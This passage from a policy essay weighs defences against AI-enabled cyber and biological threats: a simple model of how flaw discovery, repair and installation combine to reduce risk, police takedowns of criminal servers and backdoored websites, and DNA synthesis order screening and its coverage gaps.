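Coverage matters as much as speed. Let *f* be the share of dangerous flaws that defenders find, *r* the share of those for which someone writes a working repair, and *i* the share of machines that install it. If all flaws affect the same number of machines, the share of the danger removed is

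*f* × *r* × *i*

If these were 80%, 90% and 60%, for example, defenders would remove 43% of the danger. A better model that found every flaw would raise that to 54%. Getting 90% of machines to install the repairs, without finding more flaws, would raise it to 65%. Risky Business gives no such figures for Patch the Planet, which had just begun, so it is too early to say how much of the problem the programme will cover.

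Police operations against criminal networks provide firmer evidence. In June, an international group of law enforcement agencies took down 106 servers and web domains linked to one network, and Dutch police removed backdoors from 14,971 websites that the network had been using to spread malicious software. This shows that authorities can clean up thousands of sites whose owners have not done so themselves, though without the total number of infected sites, we can't tell what share they reached. Canada's intelligence service also obtained a warrant to remove malicious software from home routers and other devices.

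The benefits of a takedown can be temporary. Risky Business reports that one criminal service returned five months after a takedown, another within three months and a third within six. Closed models lead open-weight ones by about as long, so the authorities would have to repeat takedowns regularly. A fix for the original weakness lasts longer, if owners install it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

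In biology, protection can come at a different point, when a customer orders DNA from a company that makes it. Companies that screen orders check the sequence for signs of danger and may also check who the customer is. The Transformer essay recommends more rigorous screening because AI could make expert knowledge easier to get. Screening happens before the DNA ships, so it doesn't depend on defenders reacting within months, and it is much faster than developing a vaccine after an outbreak.

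How much an attacker spent on tuning a model doesn't affect the check, but the quality of the resulting design might. Screening for close resemblance to known dangerous sequences could become less reliable as models get better at designing unfamiliar ones, so companies would have to keep updating it.

Gaps in coverage may be a bigger weakness. The essay gives no figures for actual coverage. In a hypothetical case where companies with 80% of the market screened their orders and caught 95% of dangerous ones, screening would stop 76% of attackers who chose a supplier at random, but none who knew which suppliers did not screen. A rule requiring every supplier to screen would therefore be worth much more than a voluntary scheme that most suppliers joined.

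Astral Codex Ten argues that restrictions on open weights can wait until there has been a first, small attack, because AI will probably make attacks slightly worse before it makes them much worse. It notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents by non-state groups is zero. But it acknowledges that attempts are so rare that AI could improve a great deal between them. By then the weights would be public, whereas governments can tighten screening at any time. Screening would not stop someone who already had a dangerous organism, such as an insider at a laboratory.
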